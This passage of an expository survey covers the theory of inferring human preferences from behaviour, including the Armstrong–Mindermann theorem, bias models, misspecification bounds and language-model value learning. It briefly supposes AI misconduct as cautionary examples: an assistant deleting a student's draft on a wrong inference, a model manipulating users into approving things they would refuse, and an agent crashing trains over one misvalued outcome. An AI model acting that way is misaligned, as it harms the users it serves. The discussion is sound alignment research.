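| Restock the cake | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Keep cake out of the house | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A helper that guesses what the person wants loses 2 if it is wrong. If it instead chooses by coin toss, its expected loss is 1 whatever the person wants, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case expected loss.

The same holds in general. Write V(π) for the value of the helper's policy π according to a reward function R. If the person's real reward function is −R, every value changes sign, so the best result by −R is the worst result by R. The helper's regrets under the two functions are

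under R: max V − V(π)

under −R: V(π) − min V.

The helper's two regrets add up to max V − min V, the most any helper could lose under R. So whatever the helper does, at least one of the two is half that amount or more.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for agents that can't trust their reward signal. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot can't tell whether that reward is an error, or whether the shower is as good as it seems and the reward for baking cakes is the error. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to a helper that has to learn from a person's imperfect behavior instead of a faulty sensor. A reviewer of their draft thought applying the bound this way took little work and advised them to put more weight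 on their results about simplicity.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related theorem about the proportion of attainable value that an agent loses. In the simplest case, there are two states, and the agent doesn't know which is rewarded. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever one is rewarded.

These bounds concern the worst case and apply only if the opposite reward function hasn't been ruled out. A helper that knew people don't generally want to be hungry, cold and lost would do much better than the bounds suggest. But by the first theorem, it couldn't learn this from behavior alone.

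### Why simplicity does not settle it

Theorems of this kind usually pose little problem once people apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number, but almost everyone expects 10. The same principle might favor an ordinary account of the cake eater over the one about Portuguese.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, but a program that prints a million random digits usually has to contain nearly all of them, so their complexity is high.

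The difficulty is that a short program for any pair that fits the person's behavior can be turned into a short program for each degenerate pair:

1. Start with the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function that fit.
2. Apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the person's policy.
3. Add a few lines that turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, they say to follow the policy and set every reward to zero. For the greedy one, they say to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and take the action with the highest reward.

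The number of bits in the added lines depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if these steps, together with reversing the signs of a pair, never add more than c bits. Proposition 7 states that in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

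Proposition 8 is about a less obviously silly alternative. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Given −R, it turns this back into R, so it produces the same behavior:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose the cake eater is a dieter who takes the stairs and buys vegetables but can't resist cake at night. In the reversed pair, the same person wants to gain weight, so taking the stairs and buying vegetables are mistakes and eating cake is the only correct choice. The reversed pair keeps every detail of the original explanation with its sign changed, so the two differ in complexity by at most c bits.

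These two propositions, proved for any c-reasonable language, show that a preference for simplicity can't be relied on to distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite, or to exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the others (Conjecture 9). Brcic and Yampolskiy list the limits on deducing preferences as proved, which is right for the theorem and the propositions but not for the conjecture.

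### Whether the true explanation is longer

If the conjecture is right, Occam's razor would favor the wrong answers here, which is much worse than being unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgments about what is rational. They argue for the conjecture informally because they can't define "reasonable" formally, and such a definition would come close to solving the whole problem.

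One argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A complete account has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because under two of them the person never makes a mistake, and under the other every action is equally mistaken.

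Another argument is that people disagree about which actions are mistakes. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People in the same culture disagree about what is rational in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values. A division of someone's behavior into wants and errors therefore contains information about whoever made it, as well as about the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make this division without finding one.

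These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture is about its complexity relative to the shortest account of the same behavior, and human behavior is complex too. If the brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for a person's behavior might contain both. The true pair could then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to include it.

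There is a parallel in physics. The laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together account for everything that has happened. A degenerate theory, in which the "initial state" is a complete list of events and the laws do nothing, accounts for it too. But physicists can also use the real laws to work out what would have happened under other conditions, which they can't do with the list. Few people conclude from this that the real laws must be the more complicated theory, or that physicists can't find them using Occam's razor.

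The parallel with physics isn't exact. A physicist can often test what a theory implies about other conditions by creating them. The observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every state, so testing more predictions can't rule out any of the remaining explanations. The brain also may not have separate parts for wanting and planning. If behavior comes from many interacting habits, drives and calculations, the shortest program for it probably doesn't divide into a planner and a reward function. Any such division would then need extra information, as the conjecture says.

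The reviewer who found the regret bound unoriginal also called the assumption behind the conjecture strong, but accepted it after reading the reply to the review. The argument for the conjecture is plausible, but it is not a proof. Even if the conjecture is wrong and the true pair is the simplest, Propositions 7 and 8 show that the degenerate and reversed pairs are at most c bits more complex, and the choice of programming language can easily make a larger difference than that.

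### Other languages and other measures

The complexity of an object depends on the programming language used to describe it. For any two languages, the complexities they assign differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages chosen. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it.

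Requiring the language to be c-reasonable excludes this trick. Common programming languages can briefly express the required steps, such as finding the largest number in a list or changing a sign. But Armstrong and Mindermann give no value for c, saying only that it should seem low, and the reviewer pointed out that a large constant would make such results less impressive.

Even a small constant can matter. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a 10-bit difference favors the shorter explanation by about a thousand to one. A pair and its reversal could easily differ by that much, but which is shorter might depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest, which would be a poor reason to conclude that someone wants to lose weight.

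In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that count running time as well as length, since pairs such as the greedy one are slow. To choose among ten actions, the greedy planner has to look up ten rewards and work out each time what the person would do. The indifferent planner does just as well on these measures, because it never looks at the reward function and takes no longer than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the other two pairs can be made nearly as fast if the planner is allowed to read the program for the reward function, because it can then recognize what the program does and run the policy only once.

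Limiting the complexity of only one component doesn't help either. A limit on the reward function favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, and a limit on the planner favors the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the two components to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it wouldn't exclude a pair that matches the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest. Such a pair can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

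Rohin Shah points out, in a note to Armstrong's informal version of the argument, that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It therefore does not cover every method that machine learning researchers use to keep models simple. Shah thinks it suggests, but does not prove, that the other methods would fail too.

Readers of that post asked whether a few obvious constraints would be enough. One described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Requiring a reward function to favor the sandwich excludes the reversed reward function and many other dangerous ones. Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions are easy to exclude, but replied that many others remain, many of them simpler than the true one. Excluding all of those would amount to specifying the true one by hand.

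Another reply was that the constraints may be wrong. Suppose a machine assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If people are unknowingly making a terrible future more likely, the machine will conclude that they want that future. The dispute is partly about how accurately a helper needs to infer preferences. The knife example gives it enough information to avoid helping people stab themselves, but not enough to decide whether to restock the cake.

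### The gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without a further assumption. Here, the facts are the person's behavior, the conclusion is the reward function, and the further assumption is about the planner.

The comparison is a little loose, because a dieter's desire to lose weight seems to be a fact about them, and it doesn't follow that they ought to lose it. But the dieter also wants cake every night. To treat one of these desires as the preference and the other as a lapse, an observer has to judge which should guide a helper. Two observers could agree about everything the dieter does and still disagree about that.

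Hume's argument doesn't prevent people from reaching conclusions about what they ought to do, as long as they start with the right kind of assumption. Likewise, people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond what observation and a preference for simplicity provide, and hope that a small set of these would be enough for a machine to make such judgments. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts their result and concludes that methods that use only behavior must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behavior.

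Asking the dieter doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Saying "I'm trying to lose weight" is also behavior, so it is part of the policy that the observer has to explain. The statement fits both a sincere dieter and someone who is happy eating cake but says what the doctor wants to hear. An observer who believes it is assuming that people usually know what they want and say so truthfully.

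## Adding assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem puts no limits on the planner, so any reward function can explain any behavior. The most direct reply is to assume something about the planner. If an observer knows how a person falls short of their goals, the observer can infer those goals from the person's behavior.

### Noisy rationality

The usual assumption is that people choose well but not perfectly. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, also called noisy rationality, the probability that a person in state s takes action a is proportional to

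e^(β · Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The person chooses at random when β is 0 and gets closer to always choosing the best action as β grows.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that computer scientists and economists arrive at the same model of this kind from different starting points. Methods that train AI systems on people's ratings rely on a similar assumption. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), these methods assume that people give their preferences rationally and in line with their long-term objectives.

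When there are two options, the formula depends only on the difference between their values. Suppose β is 1, and a dieter values eating cake at −1 and skipping it at 1. The formula predicts that the dieter will eat cake on about 12 percent of nights. But the dieter can't resist cake and eats it on nine nights out of ten. An observer who trusts the formula takes the natural logarithm of these 9-to-1 odds, which is about 2.2, and concludes that eating cake is worth 2.2 more to the dieter than skipping it, when it is worth 2 less. Under the formula, ten nights of these choices are about nine million times as likely with the wrong values as with the right ones.

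To see what goes wrong, suppose temptation adds an amount b to the pull of the cake without adding anything to its value. The observer then sees only the sum of the preference and the bias:

V(cake) − V(no cake) + b = 2.2.

If b is 0, the person loves cake. If b is 4.2, the person is the dieter.

The formula also assumes that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is better for them. If β and every value had the opposite sign, the probabilities in a simple choice like this one would be the same. Assuming a positive β rules out this reversed explanation, but behavior alone doesn't support even this weak assumption.

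### Models of particular biases

An observer who knows which bias affects a person's choices can include it in the model of that person. Evans and colleagues did this for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is a constant. This model explains why some people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

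In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 10 to Alice and a donut is worth 6. At the start, the café is five steps away and counts as 10/6, or about 1.7. The donut shop is three steps away and counts as 6/4, or 1.5, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts as 6 and the café, now two steps away, counts as about 3.3, so she goes in.

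Alice's route is informative because she could have gone to a branch of the donut shop closer to where she started if she had simply wanted a donut. Another walker, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. Since the model specifies how temptation grows as the donut gets closer, choices made at different distances help separate the temptation from the preference.

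In a harder case, the same person eats donuts on two walks and goes to the café on one. A model without the bias infers a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59 percent probability that the person prefers the café, and a higher one if random choices are initially assumed to be less likely. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is consistent with an even split.

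Evans and colleagues used human judgments as their standard because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check. These judgments depended on what the judges knew. People who had seen evidence that Alice liked the café attributed her detour to temptation, while those who hadn't more often thought that she didn't know about the nearer donut shop or that she liked the farther one better.

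The model also treats the value of each meal before discounting as Alice's preference. But her walk is also consistent with her caring more about the present, in which case the donut was the right choice for her when she reached the door.

A bias can help an observer infer a person's preferences if the observer models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, and so reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and so shows the observer which reward is larger. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds a similar advantage in yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. In some conditions, these decisions reveal exactly how a person trades off one kind of mistake against another, even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

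Using the wrong model of a bias can be worse than using none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

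### Learning the bias from data

Nobody can list every human bias in advance, so Shah and colleagues tested whether software could learn from behavior how a person plans. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once the network imitates a person's planning, software can infer the person's reward function by adjusting that input until the network's policy matches what the person did.

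They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, so they tried two further assumptions, one at a time:

- *Some rewards are known.* The network learns the planner from tasks where the observer knows what the person wants, and then helps infer the rewards in other tasks.
- *The person is close to optimal.* The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner. The software then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

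The experiment used 12 simulated agents in place of people. They moved through mazes of 14 by 14 squares, and seven squares in each maze carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were hyperbolic discounters, some were short-sighted, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the agents also chose their moves with some randomness. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the method that relied on known rewards had the rewards for 7,000 of them.

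Shah and colleagues then planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it earned. They also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves after the walls changed.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
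| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact optimal planner, no neural network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, both ways of learning the bias did better than assuming a fixed model. But the neural network planned imprecisely, and this hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. The exact planner did better than both learned planners on all five agents that had a bias but no noise, even though it assumed that they had no bias. It did very badly on some of the noisy agents, which lowered its average. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach would need better neural planners to be practical.

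The last column shows that good predictions don't guarantee good inferences. Without the assumption that the agent was close to optimal, the software predicted the optimal agent's moves best but inferred almost worthless rewards. The exact planner predicted the moves worst but inferred the best rewards. Several moves are often equally good in these mazes, so a method can infer the goal correctly and still predict the wrong move. A developer who picked the method with the best predictions would have picked the most harmful one.

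Later work has made progress on narrower problems. *GRAIL* (2026) learns biased behavior directly from demonstrations. In small mazes with two possible goals, it identified the goal perfectly from less than half of the agent's moves, but the only bias was a habit of favoring some equally short paths over others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann formula but assigns different levels of reliability to a person's first demonstrations and to later, targeted ones, because people attend to different things in each. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays the same and studies people still learning what to do.

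Another approach is to intervene instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and who may misperceive the results. Suppose the person notices every failure but only 80 percent of successes. Two options that succeed 50 and 90 percent of the time then seem to succeed 40 and 72 percent of the time. An unbiased person whose options really succeed at those lower rates would choose in the same way. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell these two people apart better than chance, however long the observer watches.

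Confirmation bias makes people overlook the failures of an option they already believe in. The observer can test for it by making the person's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will give up on the option, while a person with a strong enough confirmation bias will probably stick with it. This test can't distinguish the person who misses some successes from an unbiased person, because both see every failure.

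This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Biechy and colleagues assume that the person wants the options to succeed and compare only two accounts of how the person learns. An intervention can show which bias on an observer's list fits best, but not whether the list includes the right one.

### Reading preferences from the mind

Armstrong and Mindermann work through one example instead of listing the normative assumptions a machine would need. In the example, the observer looks at how a decision came about as well as the decision itself.

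A poker player holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens. Only an opponent with the other two tens can win, but the opponent has been betting very confidently. The player calls the bet. The player may want money and think, based on the cards, that a win is likely. Or the player may be attracted to the opponent, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead to a call.

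If the player is a computer program, its code could show which of two methods it uses to decide whether to call. One program estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls if this is above 50 percent. The other estimates it from the opponent's behavior and calls if it is below 50 percent. But anyone reading the code has to trust that a variable labeled as the chance of winning represents that chance. With a human player, somebody would have to find out which brain patterns represent which things in the world.

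Armstrong later turned this idea into a research program. The Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit organization, describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the work, once people have built in the right assumptions. It starts from *partial preferences*. These are comparisons that a person makes in their own mental models between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The program then builds a utility function in several steps:

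1. Find the person's partial preferences and how strong they are, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind.
2. Group similar preferences together and extend them to situations the person hasn't considered, giving less weight to preferences about very unfamiliar situations.
3. Adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.
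4. Add up the weighted preferences, so that conflicting ones lead to a compromise.

The theorem about behavior doesn't apply here because mental models are not behavior. But the program needs its own normative assumption that these mental comparisons are what count as preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that this is a choice nothing in the world forces anyone to make, and describes the resulting utility function as something people construct rather than discover.

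Later steps involve more choices of this kind. In *Toy model #6*, Armstrong says that a person's rational preferences should dominate their other preferences only if the person puts great weight on their own rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to aiming for a single utility function because some human values may not be comparable. A reader of Armstrong's plan valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't say which physical systems have them. The reader doubted that standard machine learning could extend this preference to every case, and Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet.

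Armstrong also expects that when a machine tells a person what they really prefer, the person will almost inevitably disagree. The machine may have made a mistake, or the person may just dislike being told. Deciding between these explanations requires another assumption.

### How wrong an assumption can be

Every practical model of human error is at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much this affects the inferred reward function. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which inaccuracies are harmless for the standard models under two tests. The weaker test requires the inferred reward function to recommend the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

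Noisy rationality passes the weaker test even if the person doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as they take every action with some probability and the best actions are always the most likely ones. For the dieter, this means the bias has to be smaller than the preference it works against. If b were 1 instead of 4.2, the dieter would eat cake on about 27 percent of nights. The observer would underestimate how much the dieter wants to avoid cake, but would still correctly keep it out of the house. The assumption that people always choose optimally fails both tests after any error.

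The stronger test is much harder to pass. Suppose someone likes tea best, then juice, then coffee, but out of habit chooses them 50, 20 and 30 percent of the time. An observer using the Boltzmann formula correctly infers that tea is the favorite but wrongly ranks coffee above juice, an error that matters only when tea is unavailable.

A wrong value of β is the only error in noisy rationality that passes this test. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why. If a person is twice as reliable as the observer assumes, every inferred reward comes out twice as large, which leaves their ranking unchanged. This is harmless when a helper has one user, but a helper that adds up two people's inferred rewards would give double weight to the one who chooses more consistently.

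Skalse and Abate also found that both tests can fail if the observer is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that even small errors of this kind can have large effects, contrary to what they had expected. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. They found that a distance below 0.5 can't be guaranteed, however small the error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions.

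A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to bad advice. Suppose a job takes effort that a person values at −905 and pays 1,000 after a year. With a discount factor of 0.91, the person values the job at 910 − 905 = 5 and takes it. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.90 thinks the pay is worth only 900 to the person, so concludes that the effort can't be worse than −900. If a similar job then offers 903 immediately, the observer recommends it, although it would leave the person 2 worse off. The error is small compared with the pay, but as large as the margin that decided whether to take the first job. According to Skalse and Abate, estimates of how much people discount the future vary considerably.

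They also proved that two people can behave almost identically and still have opposite reward functions. For example, both may be nearly indifferent between two drinks, with one choosing tea 50.1 percent of the time and the other 49.9 percent. Skalse and Abate's scale counts confusing these two people as the largest possible error, because it ignores how strong preferences are. Yet neither person would mind much if a helper brought the wrong drink. The theorem is therefore less alarming than it sounds for minor preferences, but it does rule out a general guarantee that nearly correct data lead to a nearly correct reward function.

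These results are about the worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that observers might avoid the worst errors by considering only some reward functions, such as those that depend on a few features of the world, but the observer must then be sure that the true one is among them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more favorable result for people who are only slightly mistaken about their goal. If a person behaves in every environment as if they had a reward function close to their true one, the inferred function works about as well in new environments as the person's own behavior. The dieter doesn't meet this condition, because the reward function that best fits the dieter's behavior is close to the opposite of the true one.

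Adding an assumption about error therefore makes it possible to infer what a person wants, but the observer has to know how that person goes wrong. The standard assumption may be good enough for everyday route choices, because the road that most drivers take is usually a sensible one. It is least reliable for habits that people regularly fail to change, such as smoking or overeating, where a person might most want help.

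Behavior can rule out some assumptions about error, since a model of error that predicts badly is probably wrong, but the mazes showed that it can't confirm a correct one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a method with the wrong model of behavior still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own. The software therefore gives no warning that the model is wrong. To find out whether b is 0 or 4.2, the observer needs another kind of evidence, such as what the dieter says about the cake, and a reason to trust it.

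## Adding evidence beyond behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who sees only what a person does. An observer who could also see how the person's brain produces that behavior would have more to go on. Armstrong later compared three levels of access to an agent:

- *Black-box access* shows what the agent does in any situation, which is its policy.
- *White-box access* also shows the algorithm behind the behavior, including its parts and the connections between them.
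- *Structured white-box access* adds labels for what the parts do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

A programmer with white-box access could run the agent's source code line by line, but every variable and function would have a random name. A perfect brain scan would be like this. With structured access, the names would be informative. Armstrong thinks people have some black-box and some structured access to one another, because they can watch each other's behavior and have a built-in sense of what it means. For instance, they assume that a speaker who freezes on stage is afraid.

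### Labeling the parts

Armstrong considers simplicity a good guide for choosing among the many algorithms that can produce the same behavior, but it is a poor guide for labeling an algorithm's parts. Suppose two modules receive observations and both feed into a third, which picks the action. An observer could call the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", or swap the labels, and the diagram would look the same. The observer could also redraw the boundaries so that the first two only pass information along and the third contains everything else. This is nearly the indifferent planner again, which follows the policy whatever the reward. It is also simpler than a sensible division, because nobody has to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

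Further assumptions can exclude these labelings. For example, assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs rules out swapping the two labels. An observer of people could also assume that red faces and shouting indicate anger, or that sudden changes in someone's preferences usually come with a personal crisis. But the observer has to start with these assumptions, since a more detailed scan won't provide them.

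Armstrong leaves open how many examples it would take. In the optimistic case, a few are enough for software to find the preferences in a brain. In the pessimistic case, the brain mixes preferences, beliefs and biases so thoroughly that even many examples don't separate them. One reader argued for optimism with the example of a hockey game in which the teams switch ends for the second period. It is much easier to record that each team wants to score, and then move the goals, than to describe everyone's movements from scratch. So the shortest description might separate out the preferences by itself. Armstrong replied that the division that gives the shortest description probably isn't the one that isolates preferences, and that isolating preferences may seem simple to people only because they already think about minds that way. But he agreed that the question needs empirical work.

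Hockey is an easy case because the players are good at pursuing an obvious goal. A scan of the dieter's brain might reveal one process that responds to the smell of cake and another that keeps track of weight. Both affect the decision, but the scan would not show which is the preference and which is the weakness.

### A goal as something an agent achieves well

Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), argues that behavior can reveal a goal after all, if the agent pursues it well enough. The proposal measures how well a utility function U accounts for a policy π. If the agent's beliefs are known, the score is

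L(π, U) − K(U).

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the utility function, and L(π, U) is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π by that utility function. The agent's goal is the U with the highest score. Suppose it takes a million bits to reproduce everything that a certain chess program does. With invented figures, the scores might be:

| Proposed goal | Length of the goal in bits | Shortest program that does as well | Score |
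|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 1,000 | 200,000 | 199,000 |
| Make exactly the moves it makes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Nothing (every outcome is worth 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lose at chess | 1,000 | 100 | −900 |

Winning scores highest by far because it is easy to describe and hard to do. A goal that rewards exactly the program's own moves takes as long to describe as the policy it is supposed to explain, so it gains nothing. Losing scores worst because a trivial program that resigns at once loses more reliably. The measure therefore rejects the reversed pair as well as the degenerate pairs that simplicity alone couldn't exclude.

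It can do this because it assumes that a goal is something the agent achieves better than a simple program could. This assumption is normative because it restricts the planner. It is reasonable for a chess program but less reasonable for the dieter. "Lose weight, but have cake at night" takes only a few more bits than "lose weight", and the dieter is much better at achieving it. The measure could easily rank the longer goal higher and count the lapse as part of what the dieter wants. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a related method by Orseau and colleagues that estimates whether a system is an agent or "just a device". That method assumes that agents take the best action except for occasional random ones, so it would have the same trouble with regular lapses.

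Kosoy answers the objection that people are too incoherent to have utility functions by arguing that asking whether an AI is good for people already presupposes that they have fairly definite values. The sun's center of mass isn't perfectly well defined either, because it is unclear which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use it without trouble. If a person is more like several agents, or wants different things at different times, Kosoy would extend the theory only once the simple version had clearly failed. This is a defense of using a utility function as an approximation, but it doesn't settle which approximation fits the dieter.

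The proposal goes beyond outward behavior by treating an agent as a program that the universe is running. That program determines what a person would have done in other circumstances, which a record of their life leaves out. Kosoy also hopes the theory will settle whether a person's inputs and outputs begin at the muscles, at the surface of the brain or somewhere inside, and suspects that part of a person's inner life would count. An AI would find all the agents in its model of the world and identify its user as the one in close two-way contact with it at startup. It would then infer the user's goal from the user's program as it was before the AI had any influence, so it would gain nothing by changing the user.

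Much of this is still a plan. Kosoy conjectured that a perfect agent's behavior would determine its utility function almost uniquely, but this is false as stated. If a chess program never resigns, we can't tell from its play how much it would value what happens after a resignation. Another commenter pointed out that a very short program can pursue a goal extremely well by searching through every possibility, so a powerful agent might get a low score. The table's figure of 200,000 bits is for programs that must finish in a reasonable time, and Kosoy agrees that a realistic measure has to count computing time. Exact inference also seems possible only for a perfect agent, which needs no help. If the agent is imperfect, the AI's mistakes about its goal could cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing that goal more competently.

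### Language models and shared judgments

People distinguish what others want from their weaknesses without using brain scans or measures of program length. They rely on assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share. A language model trained on human writing may have absorbed these assumptions.

Diaries, novels, advice columns and medical notes are full of claims about what people wanted and where they went wrong, and a model can't predict such text well without predicting these claims. If someone describes to a model a person who buys vegetables, takes the stairs, eats cake every night and regrets it every morning, the model will almost certainly answer that this person wants to lose weight and has trouble with temptation. It won't suggest that buying the vegetables was the mistake. This is consistent with the theorem, because the writers had already applied their assumptions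 when they wrote the text. Armstrong expected that people would need to add such judgments explicitly, and in a sense they have already done this on a huge scale in their writing.

This may be all a helper needs for many everyday purposes. But the argument rests on how models learn, not on a direct test. The dieter would be a poor test case because stories about dieters are common. A better test would use unfamiliar situations in which people still agree about what somebody wants.

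But the model has learned what people would *say* the dieter wants. A developer who treats this as the dieter's actual preference still has to assume that such statements are good evidence of what people want, and the model's accuracy at predicting text can't justify that assumption. It also can't determine whose statements count. The dieter asks for cake at dinner and regrets it in the morning. The doctor recommends the diet, while a friend thinks the dieter only worries about weight because of other people. A model could predict all four opinions perfectly and still have no basis for deciding whether to restock the fridge.

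Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" to training data. A rater may prefer one answer to another because of a moral commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the AI. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and Spizzirri argues that more choices won't resolve the ambiguity. Written principles don't avoid the problem, because the training signal is still a fact about whether an answer matches the text. A principle like "be helpful and harmless" also leaves the model to decide what to do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Spizzirri argues that assuming people have a utility function, and using the data only to estimate it, "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", since the assumption is itself a normative commitment.

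Part of this is too strong. Whether a rater was following a whim or a commitment is a fact about the rater, and asking again a week later, or asking for reasons, would often help to establish it. The gap comes afterwards, when someone has to decide that commitments should count for more than whims. Spizzirri mainly objects to value specifications that stop changing. For example, a model trained to get users' consent might become so good at winning their trust that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the old meaning of "consent" would no longer protect them. Spizzirri favors systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, but someone would still have to judge which changes were improvements.

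The models could also end up making that judgment. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They also worry that the growing use of language models in place of human raters could leave people fewer ways to contest the values that AI systems learn. If one model is trained to match another's judgments about what people want, agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

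A good approximation of human values may also be less useful to a powerful system than to a household helper. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose values match people's except in a limited share of possible outcomes. One example is a railroad junction with two switches.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
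| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes but still crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a single wrong value can be enough for a catastrophe, however many outcomes there are. The theorem shows that such an agent could pass a test of average accuracy, but not that training is likely to produce one. The harm also depends on the agent always picking the outcome it rates highest. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting this, for example by having the agent choose at random from the options it rates highest. If it had 1,000 options and chose from the top 100, one badly overrated option would come up only 1 percent of the time.

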